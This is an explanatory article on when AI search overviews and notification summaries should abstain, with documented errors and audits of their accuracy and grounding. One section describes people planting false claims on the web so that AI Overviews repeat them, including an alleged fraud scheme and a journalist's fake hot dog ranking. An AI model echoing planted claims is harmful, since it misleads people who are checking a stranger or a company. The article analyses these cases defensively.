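# When AI features should stay silent: confidence and abstention in answers nobody explicitly asked for

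## What is an unrequested AI answer, and what can a system do instead of giving one?

An unrequested AI answer is AI-written text shown by default to someone who did not choose to consult an AI. The most familiar example is Google Search's AI Overview, a summary that appears on some results pages, usually at the top. Another is Apple's notification summaries, which condense several phone alerts into a line or two. A requested answer goes to someone who opened a chatbot, or an AI mode inside a search engine, and asked a question. Both kinds can be wrong, but they differ in whether the person chose to consult an AI and in what else the person can read if the AI produces nothing.

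AI Overviews began as a feature that people had to request. PPC Land, a search advertising trade publication, traces them to the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that Google unveiled in May 2023 and that people had to opt into. In May 2024, Google renamed it and launched it to users in the United States without requiring them to opt in. The feature had reached 200 countries by May 2025, and France, a notable holdout, followed in July 2026.

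### One search, from typed words to results page

When someone types "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge" into Google, the system first makes a trigger decision, which is the choice of whether to show an AI answer for that query. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing one. The overview should add something to what Search already offers for that query, and Google's systems should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google also tries not to show overviews for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, or for "data voids", which are searches with little good material on the web.

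That is about all Google has disclosed. It does not publish the criteria or thresholds, so Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had to study the trigger from outside in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and recorded which ones brought up an overview. It is also unclear whether the system decides before or after it writes an answer. Confidence in "the responses" could mean a forecast made from the query alone, or a check on a finished draft that the system then shows or discards.

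If the answer is yes, the system searches for pages to draw on, including pages that don't match the typed words. PPC Land describes a technique that Google calls query fan-out, in which the system runs several related searches at once. For the rice question, these might cover storage times, reheating and signs of spoilage. The models keep finding supporting pages while they write, so an overview can link to a wider range of pages than the ordinary results below it. In the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

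A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes the summary. It works with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a store of facts about people, places and things. This approach is called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes from pages it has just fetched and relies less on what it learned in training. The overview appears above the other results, with links to the supporting pages. If it is long, Google hides the rest behind a "Show more" button.

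When someone asks a chatbot the same question, they have already chosen to get an AI answer by opening the app. The model may search the web first or reply from memory, but either way the person sees only its reply, with no list of search results below it.

### Degrees of asking

Between an alert that nobody asked about and a question put to a chatbot there are several steps.

| Setting | Example | What the person chose | What is left without the AI text |
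|---|---|---|---|
| Notification summary | A phone boils six messages from a family chat about dinner down to one line | To receive the messages | The six messages |
| Keyword search | "cooked rice fridge" | To search the web | The links |
| Search phrased as a question | "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge" | To search the web for an answer | The links |
| AI Mode, a conversational tab in Google Search | "I cooked rice on Sunday and it stood out for three hours. Can I fry it on Thursday?" | An AI answer, inside a search engine | Usually links |
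| Chatbot | The same question, typed into the Gemini app | An AI answer | Nothing, or a sentence declining to answer |

Xu and colleagues found that 64.7% of searches phrased as questions brought up an AI overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. Google says that it aims overviews at more complex questions, but a search phrased as a question isn't necessarily complex. Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference exposes less experienced searchers to overviews more often.

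People also write longer queries once they have chosen an AI. In Google's early tests, AI Mode queries were twice as long as traditional searches. By October 2026 they were about three times as long, according to remarks by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A longer query gives the system more information and is decent evidence that the person wants a composed reply rather than a list of websites.

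These steps are merging, though. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described AI Overviews and AI Mode as newly joined into "one seamless Search experience". On a phone, someone can expand an overview, type a follow-up beneath it and continue in AI Mode with the original search carried over. That person has moved from an unrequested answer to a requested one, perhaps without noticing.

There is a fair objection to calling any of this unrequested when the search was a question. Someone who types a question into a search box has asked it. They want to know about the rice, and ten links are a means to that end. Google had been placing direct answers on results pages long before it had language models to write them, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page, classes overviews with knowledge panels, the fact boxes that have accompanied results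 for years. Google also reports that people who use overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results. (The evidence on satisfaction is mixed: PPC Land cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 users of the Chrome browser in which overviews made no measurable difference to it.)

The objection is right that our rice searcher asked for an answer, but the searcher did not choose to have a language model write it, or to have that text placed ahead of the pages it came from. Xu and colleagues point out that many people in that position may not realise a machine wrote what they are reading. Someone who opens a chatbot has at least had a chance to consider how far to trust one. So "unrequested" only partly fits an answer to a question typed into a search box, and it fits an answer to a keyword search better. The objection does not apply to a notification summary, because there was no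 question.

### Reach, and who can turn it off

Google put the audience for AI Overviews above 2.5 billion people a month in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). Its requested products have smaller audiences. Pichai said in July that AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users and the Gemini app had 950 million, and the app had reached 1 billion by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The three audiences must overlap heavily. The figures also measure different things. People choose to open an app, but a default feature draws its audience from anyone who searches, so the 2.5 billion is best read as a count of people exposed to AI Overviews.

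Google states on its help page that AI overviews are a core feature and that users cannot turn them off. Users can pick the "Web" filter after searching, which leaves only text links. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) describes two other workarounds. Adding "-ai" to a search removes the overview, unless the search is about AI, but this has to be repeated every time. Chrome users can also make the Web filter their default by pasting an address template into the browser's settings. When Corbett did this, he also lost features unrelated to the AI text, including top news stories, Wikipedia summaries and the use of the search bar as a calculator.

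Website owners now have more say than readers. In mid-2026, under pressure from the UK's competition regulator, Google introduced a setting that lets owners withdraw a whole site from AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Schools have pushed hardest for their own way to turn off AI answers. In November 2026 Google said that it would turn off Gemini and its search tools by default for schools and let administrators turn on each one they wanted. It did not offer search without AI. Students at a school that bans AI "will not have access to search", a Google vice president said, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). The Los Angeles district, which has half a million students, disabled overviews on its devices anyway, probably with a third-party tool, and other districts wrote browser plug-ins to do the same. Google says that Search and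 AI are "deeply integrated". That may well be true of the systems that rank results, but it is harder to accept for the summary box, which Google's own Web filter already removes.

### The alternatives to a full answer

A system that doubts its answer about the rice has more choices than speaking or keeping quiet. Roughly from least to most, it can:

1. show nothing, as when a phone leaves the original alerts unsummarised;
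2. show the links only;
3. quote one source, for instance a sentence on storage times from a food-safety agency's page;
4. give a partial answer, such as the number of days on which the sources agree, and leave out whether rice that stood on the counter is safe;
5. offer an answer behind a tap, and write it only for people who press the button;
6. answer with a hedge, meaning wording or a visual mark that tells the reader the answer is uncertain or incomplete;
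7. answer in full.

A system can quote a single source instead of generating an answer. Google's featured snippet, the direct predecessor of its AI Overview, displays a passage copied word for word from one page, with a link to that page. An AI Overview is new text assembled from several pages. A snippet can still mislead, because the page may be wrong or the passage may need its context, but the reader can see whose words they are. An overview can combine information from two accurate pages into a claim that appears in neither.

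A system can give a partial answer for reasons other than low confidence. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, quotes a Google plan for schools in which overviews will guide students through a problem step by step without giving the quick answer. Tangermann considers this a dodge, since schools had asked for no AI at all. Still, the plan shows that Google can adapt the form of an overview to its audience and isn't limited to a full answer or none.

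Hedges are only useful if they vary from answer to answer. Google warns on its help page that AI responses may include mistakes, but this applies equally to every overview, so it doesn't help readers identify the doubtful ones. Google is more specific for many of the queries it calls "Your Money or Your Life", where bad information could do real damage. For these, the overview may include advice to consult an expert or verify the information.

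Requiring a tap before showing an answer deserves more attention than it gets, because a single press turns an unrequested answer into a requested one. Google's "Show more" button does this only for the rest of the answer, since people see the opening lines before they press it.

Abstention means giving no answer, either by showing nothing or by saying that no reliable answer is available. On a results page, the reader loses comparatively little because the links are still there. In a chat, the person gets only an apology and has a reason to try another chatbot. AI Mode falls between the two, because people request its answers but it can fall back on a search engine. Google says it will generally return ordinary web results when confidence in the AI response is not high.

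Showing only the ordinary search results has two drawbacks. First, the links are least useful in a data void, which is where Google tries to withhold the overview, so some searchers avoid a bad summary but get a page of bad sources instead. Second, searchers can't tell why an overview is missing. The system might have been unsure, the topic might have been sensitive, or the ordinary results might have seemed good enough. For seven searches, Xu and colleagues found a notice in the page's code that no AI Overview was available, but it was hidden from searchers.

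### Terms for measuring silence

A system with a confidence threshold does not answer when its estimated probability of being right is below a set level. The threshold affects both coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers; for AI Overviews it was 13.7% in Xu and colleagues' sample of trending searches. Selective risk is the error rate among the queries that the system answers.

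In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 searches, answers 200 and gets 10 of those wrong, so its coverage is 20% and its selective risk is 5%. After its makers raise the threshold, it answers 120 and gets 3 wrong, so coverage falls to 12% and selective risk to 2.5%. The change removed 7 wrong answers and 73 right ones. Losing any of the 73 that would have been useful is over-abstention, which means staying silent when a correct and useful answer was available. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

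A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If those answers are right only 70% of the time, a rule of "answer only above 90%" will let through far more errors than the system's makers intended.

A statement is grounded if the pages cited for it support it, whether or not it is true. If a careless website claims that cooked rice keeps for three weeks, an overview that repeats the claim and links to the site is grounded but dangerously false. An ungrounded overview can also be correct, for example if it gives the right number of days but cites a page that never mentions rice. Google says that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products might, because high-quality web results support what they show. That is a claim about grounding, so the answer about rice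 is still only as reliable as the pages behind it.

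## What has gone wrong when these features answered?

Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, people began posting screenshots of overviews that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Journalists and users have since collected false news alerts, misleading medical answers and searches answered as if they were chat messages. These incidents show what kinds of errors occur but are a poor guide to how often, because people share funny or frightening answers and rarely share dull ones, right or wrong. Some of the searches were meant to make the feature fail, and some of the screenshots were forged. Google says in *AI Overviews*, its post about the launch, that overviews on leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression never appeared.

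Abstention could have prevented an error only if there was a warning sign before the system showed the answer, such as a shortage of good pages on the subject or a draft that didn't match its source. Google and Apple have not disclosed how confident their systems were in any of these cases, so an outsider can judge whether a warning sign existed but not whether the system detected it.

### Questions with no good answer on the web

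The BBC reported that when someone searched "How many rocks should I eat?", Google's overview answered that geologists recommend one a day. The source was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Google said that practically nobody had asked the question before and hardly anyone had written about it seriously, so the overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

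That overview was grounded in its source, so it would have passed any check that only compared the two. A check on how many sources were available would have caught it. Google calls the question a data void, and a system can look for one before it writes an answer. Searchers would have lost very little if Google had shown no overview.

The suggestion to put glue on pizza is a harder case. Plenty of cooks have written about cheese sliding off pizza, so there was presumably no data void to detect. The suggestion came from a discussion forum, in a category of posts that Google describes as sarcastic or "troll-y". The warning sign was that a single forum user recommended glue and recipe writers did not. A system that required several sources to agree before it repeated a tip would probably have left out the glue and kept the other advice, giving a partial answer rather than staying silent.

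Google made more than a dozen changes in response, several of which limited when an overview would appear. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not bring up an overview, restricted overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful, and tightened the triggers for health searches. It also limited the use of satire and humour in overviews, and cut back on user-generated content where that could lead to misleading advice.

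Eleven months later, users found that typing an invented saying into Google followed by "meaning" would produce an explanation. The example that spread was "You can't lick a badger twice", which the overview explained as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* collected more. The overview interpreted "Eat the biggest chalupa first" as advice about tackling the largest part of a challenge, and the one for "You can't golf without a fish" suggested that a golf ball might be seen as a fish because of its shape.

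Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, partly defended some of these explanations. The badger explanation deserves some credit because it is a sensible guess at what the words would mean if anybody used them, but it wrongly presented the phrase as an established saying. In Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), a reporter tried some made-up phrases, and the results page that explained them also carried a notice that nothing matched the exact words. This is the clearest documented incident in which the system could have detected that its explanation had little support.

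A hedged answer would also have been a good option here. Someone learning English who has misheard a real proverb would get more from a note that the saying doesn't seem to exist, followed by the guess, than from silence.

Google replied that for nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material available, and that an overview sometimes appears "in an effort to provide helpful context". It also said it had made changes to keep overviews from appearing for data voids. So the 2024 detector may have missed searches of this form, or Google may have preferred to let some of them through.

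### News alerts that changed the story

Apple's notification summaries work from text already on the phone, so they don't depend on the state of the web. Their errors arise when a model condenses several alerts into one line. The BBC and AppleInsider documented these examples from late 2024 and early 2025.

| What the summary told readers | What the news was |
|---|---|
| "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest |
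| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione, the man accused of murdering a US insurance executive, had not shot himself |
| A well-known darts player had won the world championship | The final was a day away |
| "Brazilian tennis player Rafael Nadal comes out as gay" | The story was about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player; Nadal is Spanish |
| The comedian Nikki Glaser had died at the Golden Globes | Glaser had "killed" as host, meaning that the jokes went down well |

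The Netanyahu line came from a grouped alert for three New York Times stories, and the BBC could not independently verify the screenshot. The Mangione line appeared under the BBC's name, followed by two accurate summaries about Syria and South Korea. A reader who knew those two were true had more reason to believe the false one.

The BBC complained in December 2024, and Apple declined to comment. After the darts and tennis errors in January, Apple promised an update to make clearer which alerts were summaries, as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* reported. Critics pointed out that this would have left the false headlines in place with a better label. After another error, involving a Washington Post story, Apple switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with the test version of iOS 18.3, and put the remaining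 summaries in italics.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, according to BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. That standard would keep the feature off permanently, and it is stricter than the one newspapers meet. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back* notes that plenty of human-written headlines contradict the stories beneath them.

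The phone had both the draft summary and the original, so a second check could have compared them. A decent check should notice that a warrant for an arrest does not imply an arrest. The Golden Globes error looks more like confident misreading, which a check could repeat. A model that takes "killed" literally when it writes the summary may well do so again when it checks.

Silence on news is still justified even if a summariser can't catch every such error, because the reader still gets a headline that an editor has already cut to one line. Apple's suspension also removed accurate summaries, but that was a small loss compared with the errors.

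A later study, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), tested the model behind Apple's summaries on deliberately ambiguous texts. In "The doctor rang the nurse because she was running late" (an invented example), "she" could be either person. Across 70,000 such workplace scenarios, 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to one profession anyway, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time.

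These percentages apply to texts built to be ambiguous, so they don't measure how often a summary of a family chat goes wrong. But the error is avoidable, because the ambiguity is in the words and a summariser can keep it or leave the message alone. A bigger model won't necessarily help. Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, invented associations in 6% of cases.

Apple brought news summaries back in the fourth test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, and for all users that autumn. Reports differ on whether they are on by default. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* says they come on automatically with Apple Intelligence, Apple's package of AI features, but this is an inference from how summaries for other apps behave, and is qualified with "it seems like".

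Accounts of the setup screen contradict it. Miller's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a step where the user chooses whether to enable the summaries. AppleInsider and an Ars Technica article that Pixel Envy quotes give the same account. The screen offers three categories of app, and only news and entertainment carries a red warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* adds that a second prompt, with "Continue" and "Turn Off" buttons, appears with the first summarised group of news alerts.

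The evidence better supports the view that users must opt in to the restored news summaries. Apple's guides for the iPad and Vision Pro fit this, since both tell users to turn summaries on and then pick which notifications to include, but neither gives the default setting on a new device. Accounts of the original version also differed. MacRumors called it opt-in, while iDownloadBlog explained that turning on Apple Intelligence turned on summaries for every app. Both can be true if people opted in to Apple Intelligence and got the summaries with it.

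A news summary in iOS 26 is therefore closer to a requested answer than an AI Overview is. Still, users agree to summaries of all later alerts with a single tap during setup, before they know which stories the phone will summarise.

A month after the feature returned in iOS 26, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of fresh controversy. Its writer remembered about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps under iOS 18 and none under iOS 26, though this is only one person's memory. Apple has said little about what it changed, so it is hard to tell whether the model improved or now withholds some summaries.

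### Searches mistaken for instructions or conversation

In May 2026, people who typed "disregard" into Google, presumably wanting a definition, got "Understood. Message disregarded" at the top of the page. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026) found that "ignore", "stop" and "remember" had similar effects. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) added "start", "finished" and "forget", and found that typing "definition" after the word didn't help. The page still had a dictionary entry for "disregard", but readers had to scroll past a large block of white space to see it.

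A month later a Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got the reply "the feeling is mutual". Mehta (2026) repeated the search in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* and got similar results. Other affectionate phrases produced a mix of endearments and ordinary explanations. Mehta then sent the original phrase to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three replied with thanks but no affection, so the search engine was more intimate than the chatbots people open for conversation.

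In both cases, the system mistook a search term for a message addressed to it, though neither reply misstated a fact about the world. What someone most likely means by a word depends on where they type it. In a chatbot, "forget" might well be an instruction. One commenter on the MacRumors article made much the same point, saying that the reply would be fine from a chatbot but that they only wanted to search the web.

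A threshold on the probability of being right would not have helped much, because "Message disregarded" isn't a claim that can be right or wrong. Checking each finished draft against its sources would have worked better. No web page could support "the feeling is mutual", so the system would have shown nothing. That would not have hurt the reader, since Google has a dictionary box for defining words, although overviews have largely taken over that job.

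Google told both outlets that overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would roll out soon. It also said the bug was unrelated to the redesigned search it had announced that week. In mid-June, Mehta wrote that the fix had not yet arrived.

### Health answers without the deciding detail

Misleading medical answers are harder to spot than the joke answers because they can look entirely normal. In January 2026, the Guardian published an investigation in which it ran health searches and asked charities and medical experts to review the overviews. Two of the searches asked for the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. eMarketer's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* reports that the overviews gave general ranges that failed to account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts cited in Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI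 Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* said that someone seriously ill could conclude that a worrying result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

Other answers were wrong. Search Engine Journal's article about the investigation reports that one overview listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The head of a cancer charity called this "completely wrong information". Another overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. eMarketer considers that advice correct but lacking context, because patients who follow it may eat too few calories. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called it "completely incorrect" and warned that it could leave a patient too weak for treatment. Jewell's judgement should count for more, since the advice was meant specifically for people with pancreatic cancer.

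Google disputed the findings. It said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews it could assess linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended expert advice. That may be true, but the liver answers would still be flawed even if every number were accurate and well sourced, and the system were rightly confident of both. The correct range depends on facts about the patient that the searcher never typed.

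A rule based on the type of question might have prevented this error, though a higher accuracy threshold would not have. A system can learn to recognise questions whose answers vary from patient to patient. It could then explain what the range depends on without giving figures, or show only the links. A doctor would ask the patient's age, and a chatbot could too, but an overview appears before anyone can ask.

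The pap test error is harder to classify. The subject is well covered and reputable pages were available, so there may have been no outward sign that the answer was wrong, which would make it a confident mistake. Comparing the summary with its linked pages would have exposed the error only if those pages were correct. In its tests more generally, the Guardian found that repeating a search could produce a different summary drawn from different sources. That is a possible warning sign, because if two summaries disagree on a medical fact, at least one of them is wrong.

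Google removed the overviews for the two liver searches. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) found that it had removed them only for the specific phrases the Guardian had flagged. Journalists could still bring up a summary with the abbreviated search "LFT reference range", according to Particle's *Google Removes AI Overviews for Select Health Searches After Safety Probe*, although later checks found that such variations had stopped producing summaries too. Google would not discuss individual removals.

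Google's 2024 post said that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one". The first round of removals looks very much like that, though the later disappearance of the variations may have been the broader fix. Either way, the feature stopped answering after a newspaper had checked its answers, and a patient who searched in December got the ranges.

### Planted claims about people and companies

People sometimes cause false answers deliberately. In August 2026, US authorities arrested two men over an alleged romance and investment fraud. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that they took roughly $1.3 million from at least 26 women. One of the men had presented himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. Revolt reported that the 49ers and the league denied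 he had played for the team. According to Fortune, the government says the scheme began in February 2022. Both men face charges of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which remain allegations.

Some of the women became suspicious and looked the man up online. According to the court document, his posts led search engines and AI to "occasionally" describe him as a real 49ers player. He appears to have used this to his advantage. In an Instagram post that has since disappeared, he shared screenshots of an AI Overview that named him as a wide receiver for the team.

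This looks like the most confident error here. The overview matched the man's profiles, so a grounding check would have passed it. A system that counted agreeing sources might have found several, all written by the same person. Google's 2024 limits on user-generated content were aimed at misleading advice, and a claim about someone's job isn't advice. The evidence against the claim was that his name was missing from the team's published roster, which a system would find only by checking the roster.

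Google could decline to show an overview about a little-known person when the only sources are profiles that the person controls. This would also suppress correct answers about many honest freelancers and small traders, but the tradeoff still seems worthwhile. People often look up a stranger because they have doubts, and links alone would have led these women to the man's own accounts, where they could at least see who was making the claim.

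The same weakness affects answers about companies. A ProPublica reporter searched for an award that a firm called Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals claimed to have won, and the overview named the firm among "recent notable recipients". The firm exists as a legal entity, but everything on its website appears to be fictional. A search for independent coverage of the award would probably have found almost nothing, the same warning sign as with the rocks.

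Scammers have also planted fake customer-service numbers, and people who trusted the numbers lost money, according to OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry names OpenAI's ChatGPT as well as Google's system, so people who chose to consult an AI were also at risk. A system can still answer the rest of the query but give a company's phone number only when it finds that number on the company's own website, and otherwise link to the site.

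## How often are search overviews wrong or unsupported?

Four research teams have run large batches of searches and checked the overviews that came back. Their reported failure rates range from 9% to more than half. The teams were checking for different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

### True, supported, complete

Grounding is a separate matter from truth, and completeness is separate from both.

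An answer can be false even when its source supports it. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article that the Miami Herald republished, describes a test by Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast. Germain wrote a blog post ranking himself first in a nonexistent hot dog eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his fictional win.

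An answer can also be true but unsupported. Xu and colleagues found that weather overviews get temperatures from Google's own data feed but link to weather sites. Those sites update constantly, so when the researchers read the pages hours or days later, the numbers no longer matched, though the overviews may well have been right when they appeared.

An answer can also mislead by omission, even if everything in it is true and supported. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, point out that feta cheese can carry listeria, an infection that can cause a miscarriage. To give an invented example, an overview would mislead a pregnant woman if it told her that feta is a good source of calcium, and linked to a nutrition site that agrees, but didn't mention this risk.

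### How the four teams worked

Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, ran its audit at the request of the New York Times. The company's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), also advertises the model that did part of the checking. The other three teams are academic. Xu and colleagues looked at trending searches, Hu and colleagues looked at baby care and pregnancy, and Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) looked at health questions more broadly.

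| Team | Searches | Dates | Grading | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | 4,326 short factual questions, in each of two rounds | October 2025 and February 2026 | GPT-5 compared answers with a key; Oumi's own model checked support | 85%, then 91% correct |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,583 overviews | March and April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast compared each claim with the cited pages | 11.0% of claims inconsistent with the pages |
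| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | September 2026 | An Oumi model checked support; GPT-4.1 applied physicians' criteria | About 57% of cited statements supported; 22.2% of a subset contained an error that physicians had named in advance |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 questions on baby care and pregnancy | April 2025 | People read and coded the answers | A third of overviews conflicted with the snippet on the same page; 11% advised seeing a professional |

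### Are the answers correct?

Oumi used SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI built in 2024 to measure how accurately language models answer factual questions. Each question has one short answer that shouldn't change over time. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Oumi found that 85% of overviews were correct in October, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3.

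These scores cover only the fact the question asked for. An overview that named the right recipient but got the history of the award wrong would still count as correct.

A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

The complaint about wrong answers in the benchmark is partly justified. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. One question asked for the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at an exhibition, but it had appeared there in two different years. If an overview gives a correct answer that differs from a faulty answer key, the grader marks it wrong. Faults in the test could therefore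 account for up to a third of the 9% that Oumi counted as errors.

Google researchers found more problems when they built a cleaner version of SimpleQA, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). Of the original questions, 119 were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. After thinning out duplicates and rebalancing the topics, the researchers had 1,218 questions left, and they dropped 145 of those (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That figure probably overstates the share of bad questions in the original, because the thinning favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong, and good models will seem to get a question wrong if its answer key is faulty.

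Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within roughly 3% of each other. This defence is weaker than it looks. Haas and colleagues designed the test for models answering from memory, without search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only about 55 out of 100 on either version. A few faulty answer keys hardly matter at a score of 55, but they could account for a good share of the remaining errors at 91.

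Google is also right that SimpleQA is unlike ordinary searching, though it isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the score. OpenAI's question writers kept a question only if at least one of four model answers to it was wrong, so the test is harder than everyday trivia. But those models had to answer from memory. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so a system with a search engine can look many of them up. Many real searches also have no short answer, such as what to do about a rash. The 91% is a fair estimate only for obscure facts with one settled answer.

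The improvement between the two rounds is more reliable than either score because Oumi used the same flawed test both times. Some coverage also quotes a 28% error rate from Google's tests of Gemini 3, but that figure is for the model alone. Google says overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

The audit's results are also harder to apply to normal searches for two other reasons. Oumi's software retried a search several times if no overview appeared, so the sample may include questions for which Google did not show one at first. Overviews also change from one search to the next, so someone who repeats one of Oumi's searches may well get a different answer. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same search on different days, only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text, and the cited pages mostly differed.

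Health questions seldom have a one-line answer, so Agnoli and colleagues graded overviews against lists of criteria. They took their questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that pairs realistic health conversations with criteria written by physicians. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. They used GPT-4.1 to check which criteria each overview met. In a sample of 3,000 answers that physicians had also graded, its grades agreed with the physicians' slightly better than the physicians' grades agreed with each other.

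Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points, and errors for only 11%. A general criterion, "no factually incorrect information", applied to 861 overviews, and 93.4% of them met it.

More worryingly, some overviews made errors that physicians had named in advance. For one question, physicians warned against checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The criteria for 2,065 overviews included at least one such warning, and 22.2% of those overviews made a named error. Even among those that had passed the general check, 28% did so, which suggests that the check is far too lenient.

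The 22.2% excludes 1,409 health overviews for which physicians had listed no possible error. Of all the overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded, about 13% contained a listed error. The true share with a medical error could be higher, because physicians can't list every possible mistake.

### From percentages to errors per hour

Miami Herald reports an estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. At a 9% error rate, that would mean 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search showed an overview, but many don't. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes that half do and estimates 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of trending searches,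 and using that share instead gives about 7 million an hour.

None of these totals is very reliable. Nobody outside Google knows how often overviews appear across all searches, and the 9% comes from a trivia test rather than from users' own searches. The number of wrong answers is surely large because so many people use Google, but changing one assumption can change the estimate sevenfold, so any headline that gives the estimate should also state that assumption.

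### Do the linked pages support the answer?

Xu and colleagues checked whether overviews agreed with their cited pages, not whether they were true. Their software split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages it could read. It classified 89.0% of the claims as consistent with the pages and 11.0% as inconsistent.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
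|---|---|---|
| No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% | The overview said that AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival; the pages named other sellers |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; the source said that it loops around without entering orbit |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% | The overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024; one source agreed and another gave 2023 |

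Contradictions are the hardest errors to excuse, because Google links to the page that proves its answer wrong. In one overview from Oumi's audit, Google said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma being inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him.

An overview should hedge when sources conflict. Another overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. It opened in 1986, and the Wikipedia page that the overview cited gave both years. A system that detected the conflict could have given both years or left the date out.

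Oumi's results on support look far worse than 11%. The New York Times reported that 37% of correct answers in October linked to pages that didn't fully support them, rising to 56% in February. In Webb's account, those percentages appear only for the 158 searches that Oumi could assess in both rounds, and they are shares of all 158. As shares of the correct answers alone, they would be about 42% and 60%. The increase amounts to roughly 30 searches, which is decent evidence that support got worse but weak evidence of how much. In a larger sample of 1,609 searches for Gemini 3, 57% of the correct answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

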